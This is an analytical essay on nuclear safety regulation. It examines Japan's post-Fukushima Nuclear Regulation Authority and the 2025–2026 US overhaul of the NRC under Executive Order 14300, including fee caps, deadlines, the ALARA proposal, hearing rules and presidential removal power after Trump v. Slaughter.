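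The government committee was probably right about the earthquake. The NRA re-examined the evidence in 2014 and found no sign that the earthquake had caused a significant leak at unit 1. NAIIC had wanted to inspect the equipment there, but a TEPCO manager told its members that a new cover over the building had left the floor pitch dark. The cover let in some daylight, and an outside review that TEPCO commissioned (2013) found that his account was wrong but not deliberately so. Whatever his motive, NAIIC depended on the operator for access even though it had parliamentary powers.

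### The dispute over capture and culture

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, NAIIC's chairman, wrote in his English preface that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and traced it to "reflexive obedience", groupism and other national habits. The preface to NAIIC's Japanese digest instead traces regulatory capture to the years of rapid economic growth, when politicians, officials and business pursued nuclear power as a shared national policy. It blames nearly 50 years of one-party rule, and lifelong careers in which officials rose by seniority and protected their organisations.

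Nobuo Ikeda, a commentator who thinks the dangers of radiation are exaggerated, objected to the English version. In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* he accepted that the government had been captured, but wrote that capture was not a Japanese concept and that lobbying was more intense in the United States. He argued that if national character were the cause, plants elsewhere would be safe. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Scientific American that officials move into industry in many countries with large bureaucracies.

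They are right that culture mattered. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and had the same regulator, but Tohoku Electric had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. At Tokai 2, south of Fukushima, the owner had been raising a wall around its pumps because Ibaraki prefecture had published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The wall was unfinished, but two of the three generators survived. NAIIC attributed both plants' escape to luck. At Tokai, though, an authority without a stake in the plant had produced its own tsunami estimate, whereas NISA never produced one for Fukushima before TEPCO did.

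The courts have been more cautious than NAIIC about whether better regulation would have prevented the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. The judges reasoned that even if the minister had ordered TEPCO to build a sea wall based on the 2002 forecast, the tsunami would probably have flooded the plant anyway, because it was larger and came from more directions than forecast. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, and in June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. These courts were ruling on the liability of the state and of individuals, and they doubted that the forecast was reliable enough to compel action, but a regulator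 can ask for protection with less proof.

The evidence for capture is strongest on the rules for existing plants, where NISA and the NSC repeatedly accepted the companies' view for almost 20 years. It is weaker on enforcement, given what happened in 2002. TEPCO's report on the accident denied blame, but Lukner and Sakaki note that after a public outcry the company accepted many of the criticisms in late 2012 and early 2013. Calling this capture can also obscure the government's part. The utilities were pursuing a policy that METI had set and subsidised, so a NISA official who opposed them was also opposing his own ministry.

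### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Kan's government first proposed a regulator under the Ministry of the Environment with an official at its head. The LDP, which had built the old system but was then in opposition, insisted on a commission independent of ministers, partly because it thought Kan had interfered in the emergency. The LDP prevailed, and the Diet passed the law creating the commission in June 2012.

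The NRA replaced NISA and the NSC on 19 September 2012. It has a chairman and four other members, whom the prime minister appoints for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. The law requires them to exercise their powers independently, and the prime minister can dismiss them only on a few grounds, such as incapacity or misconduct. The NRA is part of the Ministry of the Environment, but the ministry cannot direct its safety decisions. The Cabinet must report to the Diet each year on how it has acted on NAIIC's recommendations.

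The law bars staff of the NRA's secretariat from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power, though it allowed exceptions for the first five years. This "no-return rule" removes the old incentive to please a future employer. It does not stop METI officials from moving to the NRA, and most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA. Hiroshi Katayama, who became head of the secretariat in 2022, began his career in METI's predecessor.

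The NRA also gained the power, which NISA had lacked, to apply new standards to plants that already have licences. It issued its standards in July 2013, and every reactor had to meet them before it could restart. They cover tsunamis, long blackouts and severe accidents. Operators also had to build a backup control centre in case of a terrorist attack, within a fixed period. In April 2019 they asked for more time, and the NRA refused. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline for its Sendai 1 reactor and shut it down in March 2020 for several months. The NRC had accepted a similar request for more time at Davis-Besse in 2001.

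Politicians soon began to reassure the public by calling the standards the strictest in the world. The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said in 2014 that the Sendai reactors met the standards but that he would not call them safe. A ten-year review of the accident, which the International House of Japan (2026) has put online in English, warns of a new "safety myth".

### The operating-period law of 2023

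The 2012 reform also limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved it. Lawmakers chose the 40-year figure without deriving it from an engineering limit on reactor life. By mid-2024 the NRA had approved extensions for eight reactors.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and fuel prices rose, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked his officials for ways to get more out of existing reactors. METI proposed that time a reactor spent idle because of safety reviews, court orders or other causes its owner could not foresee should not count toward the 60-year operating limit. A reactor idle for ten such years could then run until it was 70. The proposal also moved the limit from the NRA's statute to the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers. METI's minister would decide on extensions, considering factors such as the stability of the electricity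 supply. In return, the NRA would check each reactor at 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

The NRA's members approved their part of the plan by four votes to one on 13 February 2023. They had rarely settled an important matter by a divided vote. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against, said that no new scientific or technical finding justified the change and that it did not make reactors safer. He also objected that the longer the NRA took over a careful review, the older the reactor would be when it reached its limit. Another member, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted in favour but complained that the discussion had proceeded as if the NRA had to meet someone else's deadline. The Diet passed the law on 31 May 2023.

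There is a good argument for the law. In July 2020 the NRA had already said that how long the country should use its reactors was a question of energy policy, on which it should not give an opinion. American operators can renew reactor licences beyond 60 years, and the NRC has no fixed upper limit. Under the law, METI decides how long a reactor may run, but the NRA can still stop any reactor that fails its standards, and its checks now start ten years earlier than the old limit.

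How the change came about is more worrying. In December 2022 a campaign group, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, disclosed that the NRA's secretariat had been discussing the plan privately with METI. The NRA acknowledged seven meetings that began in July, before its members had discussed the plan publicly. The no-return rule could not prevent this, because nobody had changed jobs. The members voted while the cabinet was waiting to send its bill to the Diet. They remained formally independent, but METI had written the proposal and the government had set the timetable.

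### Tsuruga 2 and the events of 2025 and 2026

The NRA was less accommodating with an individual plant. Japan Atomic Power, which the utilities own, applied in November 2015 to restart its Tsuruga 2 reactor. The standards forbid important safety structures above a fault that may move, which generally means one that has moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. In 2020 the NRA's reviewers noticed that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples, for example by changing "unconsolidated" to "consolidated". The NRA twice halted the review over problems with the company's data.

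On 13 November 2024 the NRA rejected the application, its first refusal under the 2013 standards. Ishiwatari had led the geological review until his term ended that September. The reviewers could not rule out that a nearby fault was active and ran under the reactor building. They did not have to prove that it did, because the company had to dispel the doubt. In 1993, by contrast, the NSC had asked the companies to help justify a rule it already had. The refusal was expensive for the owner, which has only one other reactor and had none running. It was also a relatively clear case, because the fault was very close to the reactor and the applicant had damaged its own credibility. The company said it would apply again.

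The government moved further towards nuclear power in 2025. In February the cabinet approved an energy plan that dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible and aimed for about 20 percent of electricity from nuclear plants in 2040. The new operating-period rules took full effect on 6 June. In July the NRA approved the restart of Tomari 3 in Hokkaido after a 12-year review, which suggests that government pressure had not shortened this review much.

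TEPCO restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 on 21 January 2026, its first reactor restart since the accident. It shut the reactor down about a day later because an alarm sounded during work with the control rods, then started it again in February. The NRA had barred the company from operating the plant between 2021 and 2023 because of failures in its security against intruders. TEPCO had planned to start unit 7 first, but it missed the October 2025 deadline for that unit's anti-terrorism facility, and unit 7 must stay shut until the facility is finished.

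Also in January 2026, Chubu Electric disclosed that it had probably manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had told the NRA that it calculated 20 versions of the ground motion for a scenario and used the one closest to the average. In fact, its staff had generated many more and chosen the set they wanted. Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, called this fabrication. The NRA stopped the review and sent inspectors to the company.

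The NRA's reviewers did not detect the manipulation, and in 2023 they broadly accepted the plant's design earthquake. They learned of the manipulation from an outside tip in February 2025. Whistleblowers exposed both this case and the TEPCO affair, but the NRA responded faster than NISA had and did not leave the company to investigate itself.

To catch this kind of selection without a tip, the NRA needs people who can repeat an applicant's calculations. The NRA has had about 1,000 staff since 2014, when it absorbed NISA's technical support body and roughly doubled in size. It has struggled to recruit young engineers as fewer students choose the field. Its workload may also grow. In November 2025 Kansai Electric began surveying its Mihama site for a new reactor, the first such step in Japan since the accident. The company favours a design the NRA has never licensed.

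## Fixed deadlines: the 2025 executive order and the rules written under it

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Trump wanted to rule out reviews as long as some in Japan, where the NRA took 12 years to approve the restart of Tomari 3 and nine to reject Tsuruga 2. The order also gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its own rules.

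### The reasons for the order

Trump's order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), makes both strategic and promotional arguments. It says nuclear energy can free the country from dependence on "geopolitical rivals" and power industries such as artificial intelligence. Companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two that the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump's explanation was that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the economic and geopolitical costs.

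The comparison does not show that regulation caused the decline. It is also an odd benchmark for a safety regulator, because the AEC approved most of the 133 reactors while it had a duty to promote them, and before anyone had realistically tested their emergency cooling.

Trump also accused the NRC of drawing out reviews to collect more hourly fees. That is unlikely, since Congress sets the agency's budget, and a slow review changes who pays but not how much money the agency has. A better argument for limiting the fees is that the NRC does not bear the cost of its own delays.

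Section 3 of the order goes further than the ADVANCE Act, in which Congress told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Under the order, the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and the NRC must consider the benefits to economic and national security when it licenses reactors. This comes close to the AEC's double mandate, but the order applies only as far as the law allows, so it cannot replace adequate protection as the test for a licence.

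### Deadlines and fee caps

The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to reach a final decision on an application "to construct and operate a new reactor of any type", counting from the first required step in the process. The NRC must set shorter deadlines where it can, and may pause the count only for a failure by the applicant. A refusal would also count as a final decision, but the order requires deadlines that let a reasonably diligent applicant get through the process "successfully".

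To enforce the deadlines, the order requires fixed caps on what the NRC bills for each review. The NRC set these caps, effective 1 October, in its June 2026 fee rule. Each cap covers work from the day the NRC accepts a complete application until its decision. The NRC based the ceiling for each type of application on the hours that past reviews took, excluding unusual cases and allowing for expected savings. It then looks for a lower cap to fit each application. It can raise a cap only for a problem that a diligent applicant could have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that adds substantially to the time or work.

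If a review exceeds its cap for any other reason, neither the applicant nor other licence holders pay for the extra hours. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, objected that no law provides money for those hours. The NRC replied to such comments that overruns were unlikely, that it would finish a review even if it exceeded the cap, and that the law lets it exclude some activities from the costs it must recover.

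Other commenters warned that staff would avoid work that might break a cap and that applicants would have less reason to cooperate. The NRC instead expects caps to push staff to find the important safety issues early. Both effects are plausible. If a reviewer finds a doubtful point after the applicant's bill has reached its cap, the NRC has to absorb the cost of the extra hours, which the applicant would previously have paid. The applicant then saves nothing by answering quickly, and the reviewer's managers have a new reason to ask whether the point matters.

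The NRC set the fee caps before the deadlines they are supposed to enforce. The same fee rule left the binding deadlines to "a future rulemaking", so the 18-month deadline was still a target in mid-2026.

### A worked example

A deadline limits the hours staff can spend on a review. Suppose 25 reviewers work full time on one application, each for 1,500 hours a year. In 18 months they can put in 25 × 1,500 × 1.5 = 56,250 hours. If a full review needs 75,000 hours, they are 18,750 hours short, or a quarter of the work. These figures are invented, though 1,500 is close to the NRC's own planning figure of 1,481 hours of direct work per person per year.

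| Way to close the gap | What it requires | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | Staff drop a quarter of their inquiries | Depends on which ones they drop. Staff may learn that a question was trivial only from the answer. |
| Narrower scope | Staff leave out whole topics | Small if they have already reviewed the topic, for example in a certified design. Serious if they wrongly class a topic as minor, as happened with the relief valve at Three Mile Island. |
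| Stricter acceptance | The NRC returns weak applications before the clock starts | Probably good, because staff begin with better evidence. The applicant's total wait may be no shorter. |
| Better applications | The applicant does work that would have cost staff 18,750 hours | Good if the work is sound, though the regulator relies more on the applicant's analysis. |
| More staff | 34 reviewers instead of 25 | Scrutiny stays the same if the new people are competent, but training them uses up part of the 18 months. |
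| Extension | 24 months instead of 18 | Scrutiny stays the same. If the cap covered only the first 56,250 hours, the NRC would absorb about $2.9 million at the advanced-reactor rate of $154 an hour. |

The order rules out an extension unless the applicant is at fault. It also requires staff cuts but lets the NRC expand the teams that license new reactors. These terms push the NRC mainly toward the first four options. Two probably help safety and two may harm it, but an outsider would see the same result from any of them, a decision within 18 months.

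### The deadline for rewriting the rules

Section 5 of the order required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance. The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to make them final. At least 20 officials were to draft them, working with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, an office Trump had set up to cut federal spending and staff.

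The NRC began with easy changes. On 26 November 2025 it repealed some procedural rules that it considered redundant or inconsistent with statute, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In March 2026 officials told a public meeting that they were on target to meet the executive order's 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules, according to Power Magazine.

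The NRC missed the order's deadline for more than half of the rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the NRC's own planning page, lists 28 rulemakings under the order as of 1 September. The final dates for nine had already passed, four were due later in 2026, and 15 were due in 2027, the last in October. The NRC issued at least three of the four by the deadline: the contested-hearing rule, the ACRS rule, and the rule on reusing data from DOE and military reactors. That makes about a dozen of the 28 issued by the deadline, though the ACRS rule was not yet in force.

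The finished rules were also mostly the less important ones. According to FedScoop, the NRC called the data rule, completed on 22 October, "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the order. Most of the earlier rules covered matters such as fees, hearings, foreign ownership and freedom-of-information requests. The rules on radiation, plant security, environmental reviews, siting, the oversight of running plants, and microreactors (very small factory-built reactors) were still proposals.

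The White House contributed to the delay. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews each major rule before the NRC proposes it and again before it becomes final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) found that each review of an NRC rule takes 70 days on average, so two reviews take about a quarter of the 18 months. The public usually got 30 days to comment, and sometimes 45.

Missing the deadline carried no penalty, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. The delay was probably good for safety, because comments on the radiation and siting proposals closed on 31 August. To meet the deadline, the NRC would have had 12 weeks to answer them and get both rules through the White House.

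People outside the agency also had little time. Between 24 June and 27 July 2026 the NRC published eight proposed rules under the order. Judi Greenwald, head of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, asked for a public meeting with the commissioners about the rules as a whole. Nieh replied by letter on 16 July that the commissioners had planned such a meeting but decided to rely on staff-led meetings about each rule. Greenwald (2026), in *The Urgency of NRC Reform*, supports the overhaul but writes that the commissioners must make sure the rules "work as a system".

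### Part 53 and the radiation proposal

Congress asked the NRC for Part 53, a licensing route for new kinds of reactor, in 2019, six years before the order. The NRC finished it in March 2026, about 21 months before Congress's deadline, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Companies may still use the older rules instead.

Part 53 mainly changes the role of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways an accident could happen and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Under the older rules, this assessment mostly supplements detailed requirements. Under Part 53, it helps determine which equipment counts as important to safety, how large the emergency zone should be and how much security the plant needs. Applicants also propose the risk measures and targets that their design should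 meet. This suits reactors that the older rules were not written for, but the applicant produces the estimates, and they are weakest for designs that have never run.

The final version of Part 53 also dropped a proposed requirement that plants keep the public's doses from radioactive discharges "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC explained that a reference to its general radiation rules was sufficient, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *What Part 53 Previews For Future Rulemakings* (2026). In July the NRC proposed removing ALARA from those general rules too.

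ALARA requires a plant to reduce doses below the legal limit when it can reasonably do so. Suppose a repair would give a worker 10 millisieverts of radiation, well under the American limit of 50 a year, and an inexpensive lead screen would cut that to 6. Under ALARA the plant should use the screen. The July proposal would replace ALARA with fixed dose thresholds that trigger particular actions, so the plant would have to act only if 10 millisieverts exceeded the relevant threshold. The proposal would also let some workers average their doses over several years and let companies request higher limits for the public in certain places. The final version is due in February 2027.

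The scientific dispute is over the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero. If small doses are harmless, ALARA wastes money, but if the model is right, dropping ALARA would cause some additional cancers, probably too few to distinguish from the ordinary rate. A regulator could reasonably reopen the question. But section 5(b) of the order directed the NRC to "reconsider" both the model and ALARA and described them as "flawed" in the next sentence, so the NRC knew which answer the president wanted before it began.

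### The November rules on hearings and the ACRS

The contested-hearing rule, which the NRC published on 3 November, covers cases in which someone challenges an application on a specific point. It sorts most of these cases into three tracks by complexity. Past hearings often took years. According to the National Law Review (2026), the NRC expects hearings to take less than six months in the fastest track and about 11 to 13.5 months in the other two.

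Hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review, but under the new rule they begin as soon as practicable after the judges accept a challenge. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said a hearing would finish "at the same time or before" the staff's review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This removes a source of delay, but a hearing that ends first cannot examine the staff's final reasoning. Each case also has a standard completion date, after which anyone who raises a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record.

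The NRC also reduced what the parties must disclose. Its staff no longer have to produce a hearing file, and the rule now formally excludes nonpublic drafts and some internal communications, which parties already commonly withheld. In the emergency cooling hearings of 1972, internal memoranda were among the critics' best evidence. In response to public comments, the NRC dropped plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue the merits of their case before the judges had accepted it.

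The rule on the ACRS follows section 4(b) of the order, which directed the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. The rule limits the committee's reviews and ends its examination of the NRC's safety research, which took place every three years. It also removes the committee's right to recommend that the commissioners start a new rule and to get an answer within 90 days. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission had wanted to strengthen the committee's power to start new rules. The commissioners can still ask the committee for particular studies.

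The NRC treated the change as uncontroversial, and the committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also wanted the committee to concentrate on new safety issues. Dropping routine licence renewals is sensible, but the rule saves very little money. As reported by The Vanguard USA (2026), the NRC estimates savings of about $390,000 a year at the higher of its two discount rates, or 0.04 percent of the agency's budget.

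### The letter from Congress

On 18 September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that write the NRC's budget, sent Nieh a letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had studied how so many changes would together affect safety. The radiation proposal concerned them most. They asked 17 questions and wanted answers within 15 days.

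In rules issued over the next two months, the NRC responded to similar concerns from commenters by insisting that its safety standards had not changed, and it added a subsection to the rule on DOE and military data to confirm this. That answer is reasonable for the hearing rule, which changes when and how people can challenge an application but not the test for a licence. It doesn't work for the radiation proposal, which would change the standard itself.

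### How long reviews now take

The NRC's supporters most often cite the construction permit for Clinch River in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, plans to build the country's first BWRX-300 there, a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. The NRC approved construction in 14 months. An article on Freedom Bunker (2026) that favours the reforms quotes Nieh: "Four months ahead of schedule is what the new NRC looks like." It contrasts the 14 months with an earlier estimate of 36.

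The 36 months were a general planning figure. After accepting the application in July 2025, the NRC set a schedule of about 17 months (S&P Global, 2025), and the review finished about three months early. TVA had also done a lot of the work beforehand. It already held an early site permit, and the NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application* dates the pre-application discussions from February 2022 to April 2025. The 14 months exclude those three years. Early discussions can resolve problems with little effort, so the time may have been useful, but comparisons with older reviews should include it.

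The order's 18-month deadline is for an application to construct and operate a reactor, but Clinch River's permit covers only construction. TVA still needs a separate operating licence, which the NRC has said could take up to 36 months, according to Utility Dive.

The NRC approved the construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in March 2026. Greenwald gives the review time as 18 months against a schedule of 27. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) reports that the NRC finished five months ahead of its original timeline, which would make it about 22 months. One count may end with the staff's review and the other with the commissioners' decision. Nuclear News also reports that in July 2025 the NRC moved its target up to the end of that year, then missed it by three months.

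Greenwald expected a third construction permit, for Long Mott in Texas, to meet its 18.5-month schedule. Licence renewals have also sped up. The NRC renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest review of a second renewal. In the year from the order to May 2026, it renewed 18 licences.

The NRC completed these reviews before the new hearing and ACRS rules could apply to them. TerraPower's review began in 2024, before the order. The new rules therefore cannot explain most of the time saved so far, although the order's targets may have pushed staff to work faster.

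### Less waste or less scrutiny

Supporters of the order think the NRC has cut waste. When Trump signed it, Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the largest American nuclear plant operator, complained that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Greenwald credits the faster reviews to disciplined project management and clear communication. Her explanation is supported by the fact that reviews got shorter while the old requirements still applied. TerraPower's late permit is also some evidence for Nieh's assurance that staff will take longer when they need to.

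Critics worry that staff are examining less. At a hearing in May 2026, senators asked whether staff cuts and the push for efficiency would lead to "skipped steps". The NRC is also weakening several checks at once, including the ACRS, the hearings and the public's time to comment, so if one misses a mistake, the others are less likely to catch it. According to Freedom Bunker, a GAO review of the NRC's staff losses found that most of the people interviewed were not worried about safety or delays, but the GAO said it was "too soon to assess" whether more efficient methods had made up for the losses.

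The length of a review cannot settle this, and neither can the absence of accidents, since none of the newly approved reactors is running. Better evidence would come from records that the NRC already keeps or could easily collect:

- Hours by type of work. If staff now spend less time waiting for documents and rewriting reports, the NRC has cut waste. If they run fewer independent calculations, it has cut scrutiny.
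- What the staff's questions achieved. If the questions they no longer ask rarely led a company to change its design, little was lost.
- Internal dissent. NRC staff can file formal objections to a decision, and Murray and Kaptur asked for every one that concerned the overhaul, along with the ACRS's letters and the managers' replies.
- Work that staff put off. Murray and Kaptur also asked which reviews and inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make room for the new rules.
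- Radiation records. They wanted ten years of workers' doses, so that Congress could tell whether exposure rises after ALARA goes.

The most direct test would be for outside engineers to review a sample of the fast-track applications again, without a deadline, and see whether the staff had missed anything serious. This would be expensive, and the companies would have to share proprietary designs with the reviewers.

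Otherwise the first strong evidence will probably come when TVA and TerraPower apply to operate their plants. A construction permit can leave some safety questions until then, and reviewers may find problems they should have caught earlier. By that point the companies will have spent heavily on construction, as Justice Douglas worried would happen with the Fermi reactor. Section 5(f) of the order would make these problems harder to fix, because it directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun.

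## Presidential control of the regulator's members, rules and staff

The NRC is an independent commission, and a president cannot change its statute by executive order. President Obama's 2011 order said only that independent agencies "should" review their old rules. Executive Order 14300 sets out what the NRC "shall" do, and the agency has treated the order as binding. The NRC's account of its response lists a reorganisation and staff cuts among the things the order "requires". In June 2026 the agency also reorganised its computing office because of the order, a spokesperson said in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

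This is partly because Congress had asked in 2024 for faster licensing and some commissioners agreed with the order's aims. But President Trump had also gained ways to make a reluctant commission comply.

### How the law was meant to protect the commissioners

The NRC's statute contains several protections, most of them common to American independent commissions:

| Rule | What it guards against |
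|---|---|
| Five members with one vote each, and a quorum of three | One official settling a safety question alone |
| Five-year terms, one of which ends each 30 June | A new president replacing everyone at once. Through expiring terms alone, it takes almost two and a half years to fill three seats. |
| No more than three members from one party | A commission in which nobody is inclined to object |
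| Senate confirmation | Nominees whom only the president finds acceptable |
| Removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | Dismissal over a vote the president dislikes |

Most of these rules depend on the last one. Staggered terms do not slow down a president who can dismiss members whenever he likes. The party limit caps the president's party at three seats, but nothing forces him to fill the others. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, also has five seats, but after Trump's dismissals it had two members, both from his party, according to the National Law Review.

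The protections also had gaps from the start. The president chooses the chairman from among the members and can replace him at any time without giving a reason, and since 1980 the chairman has managed most of the agency's work. AEC commissioners had the same removal clause before the NRC existed. It kept the president from punishing commissioners who resisted him, but it did little for safety because it gave them no reason to resist, and the pressure on them came from Congress and from their own duty to promote reactors.

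### Dismissals and appointments in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14300, the White House told Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email that his position was terminated immediately, and gave no reason. Hanson, a Democrat whom Trump first appointed in 2020, had chaired the NRC under President Biden, and his term ran until June 2029. He said the president had dismissed him without cause and contrary to law. A White House spokeswoman did not accuse him of neglect or misconduct, but said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction.

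Trump probably did not fire Hanson over a particular reactor decision. He dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the ABA Journal describes a campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists. But Hanson's firing showed the other commissioners that the removal clause would not protect them. In September 2025 Bradley Crowell, one of the two remaining Democrats, told senators that the administration could fire him any day for reasons he would not know.

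Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned that summer with about a year of her term left. The commission then had only three members: the chairman, David Wright, and two Democrats, Crowell and Matthew Marzano. Dismissing either Democrat would have left the NRC without the quorum it needed to approve the rules that Trump wanted. This may have protected the two men better than the removal clause did, until the Senate confirmed two more commissioners, Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver, in December.

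Nieh had once run the NRC's reactor office and came back to the agency from Southern Nuclear, a company that operates reactors. Trump made him chairman in January 2026 in place of Wright, who stayed on as a commissioner. Within a year of taking office, Trump had filled three of the five seats, whereas expiring terms alone would have let him fill one.

Still, the commission kept its two Democrats. All five members testified to the Senate in May 2026, and Crowell criticised the loss of staff, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The threat of dismissal had not silenced him, though it may have affected what commissioners say in private.

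### The Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump had dismissed, sued to get her job back. Lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court let Congress limit the president's power to remove FTC members. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 and held that the FTC's removal clause violated the Constitution.

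Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who wields part of it. In 1935 the Court had described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts called that work executive, because the agency issues binding regulations, enforces them through its own hearings and sues in federal court.

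The Court ruled only on the FTC, but its reasoning very probably covers the NRC, which also writes binding rules, decides licensing disputes in its own hearings and penalises companies that break its rules. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent names the NRC among the agencies whose heads a president could now remove without cause. On the same day, the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The NRC would struggle to claim a similar tradition, since Congress created it in 1974 out of an agency that made nuclear weapons.

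Hanson's dismissal was therefore probably lawful under the Constitution as the Court now reads it, even though it violated the statute. The president can almost certainly dismiss Hanson's former colleagues at will too.

The Court left open whether a president can also remove officials whom the head of an agency appoints. For the NRC, this could matter more than the power to remove commissioners. The commission appoints the administrative judges who hear contested licence cases, and staff directors sign many licences. If the president could dismiss these judges and directors directly, the White House could influence individual licensing decisions without going through the commissioners.

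The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a quorum or a supermajority, or by taking back some of the powers it has given these agencies. The NRC already has a quorum rule. Requiring four votes would mean that every decision needed support from at least one member outside the largest party, but it would also let two members block any decision. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto any attempt to reduce his regulatory power, so Congress might need the votes to override him.

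### The argument for elected control

Roberts defends presidential removal on democratic grounds as well as on the text of the Constitution. He argues that voters cannot hold a president responsible for officials who use his power but can ignore him. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary that favours the ruling, quotes his view that if the president can remove officials, "then, and only then" are they accountable to him, and he to the people. Gorsuch added that the old idea of neutral experts charting the nation's path now looked "quaint".

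This argument has some force in nuclear regulation. Deciding how much risk adequate protection allows is partly a value judgement, and it is fair to ask why five unelected people should make it. The Kemeny Commission, which was not trying to speed up licensing, also proposed a head of the NRC whom the president could remove at will. Elected legislators support much of the current policy too. An opening statement at a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee hearing (2026) described the committee's efforts to get the NRC to work "smarter, faster and cheaper".

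The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. They also asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting from the Supreme Court's September 2025 interim order in *Trump v. Slaughter*, wrote that unlimited removal lets a president extinguish an agency's "bipartisanship and independence". An elected Congress also wrote the statutory removal clause, and a president signed it.

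The accountability argument works less well for reactor safety than for most regulation. Voters can see slow licensing and high electricity prices while the president responsible is still in office. But a reactor may run for 60 years, and a weakness that reviewers missed in 2026 might not show for decades. A president who can remove regulators gets credit for quick approvals and will probably have left office before anyone discovers a mistake. This delay may have been a good reason for Congress to protect regulators from removal.

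### White House review of the NRC's rules

Trump also took control of the rules. Executive Order 14215, which he signed on 18 February 2025, requires the White House reviews that slowed the NRC's rewrite of its regulations. Earlier presidents had left independent agencies out of these reviews. The order also lets the budget office adjust an agency's spending to fit the president's priorities, and bars federal employees from adopting an interpretation of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

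This last provision could affect every licence at once. For example, the attorney general could change the standard by issuing an official interpretation of "adequate protection", without mentioning a particular reactor. There is no public sign that the administration has done this.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance complained that the White House office reviewing the NRC's rules had never handled them before and had no expertise in them. The alliance also said that the industry and other outsiders could no longer see how the rules were being written. The NRC had often published drafts while the commissioners were still considering them, as it did with an early version of Part 53. Under the new system, outsiders usually see a rule only after the White House has cleared it, so they find it hard to tell whether the safety staff, the commissioners or the White House budget office made a change.

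In their letter, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, Murray and Kaptur also asked how the NRC had developed and approved each of the rules and requested the commissioners' voting records. The records could show whether commissioners accepted a change that staff had opposed, but they might not include White House comments.

### Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency and the DOE

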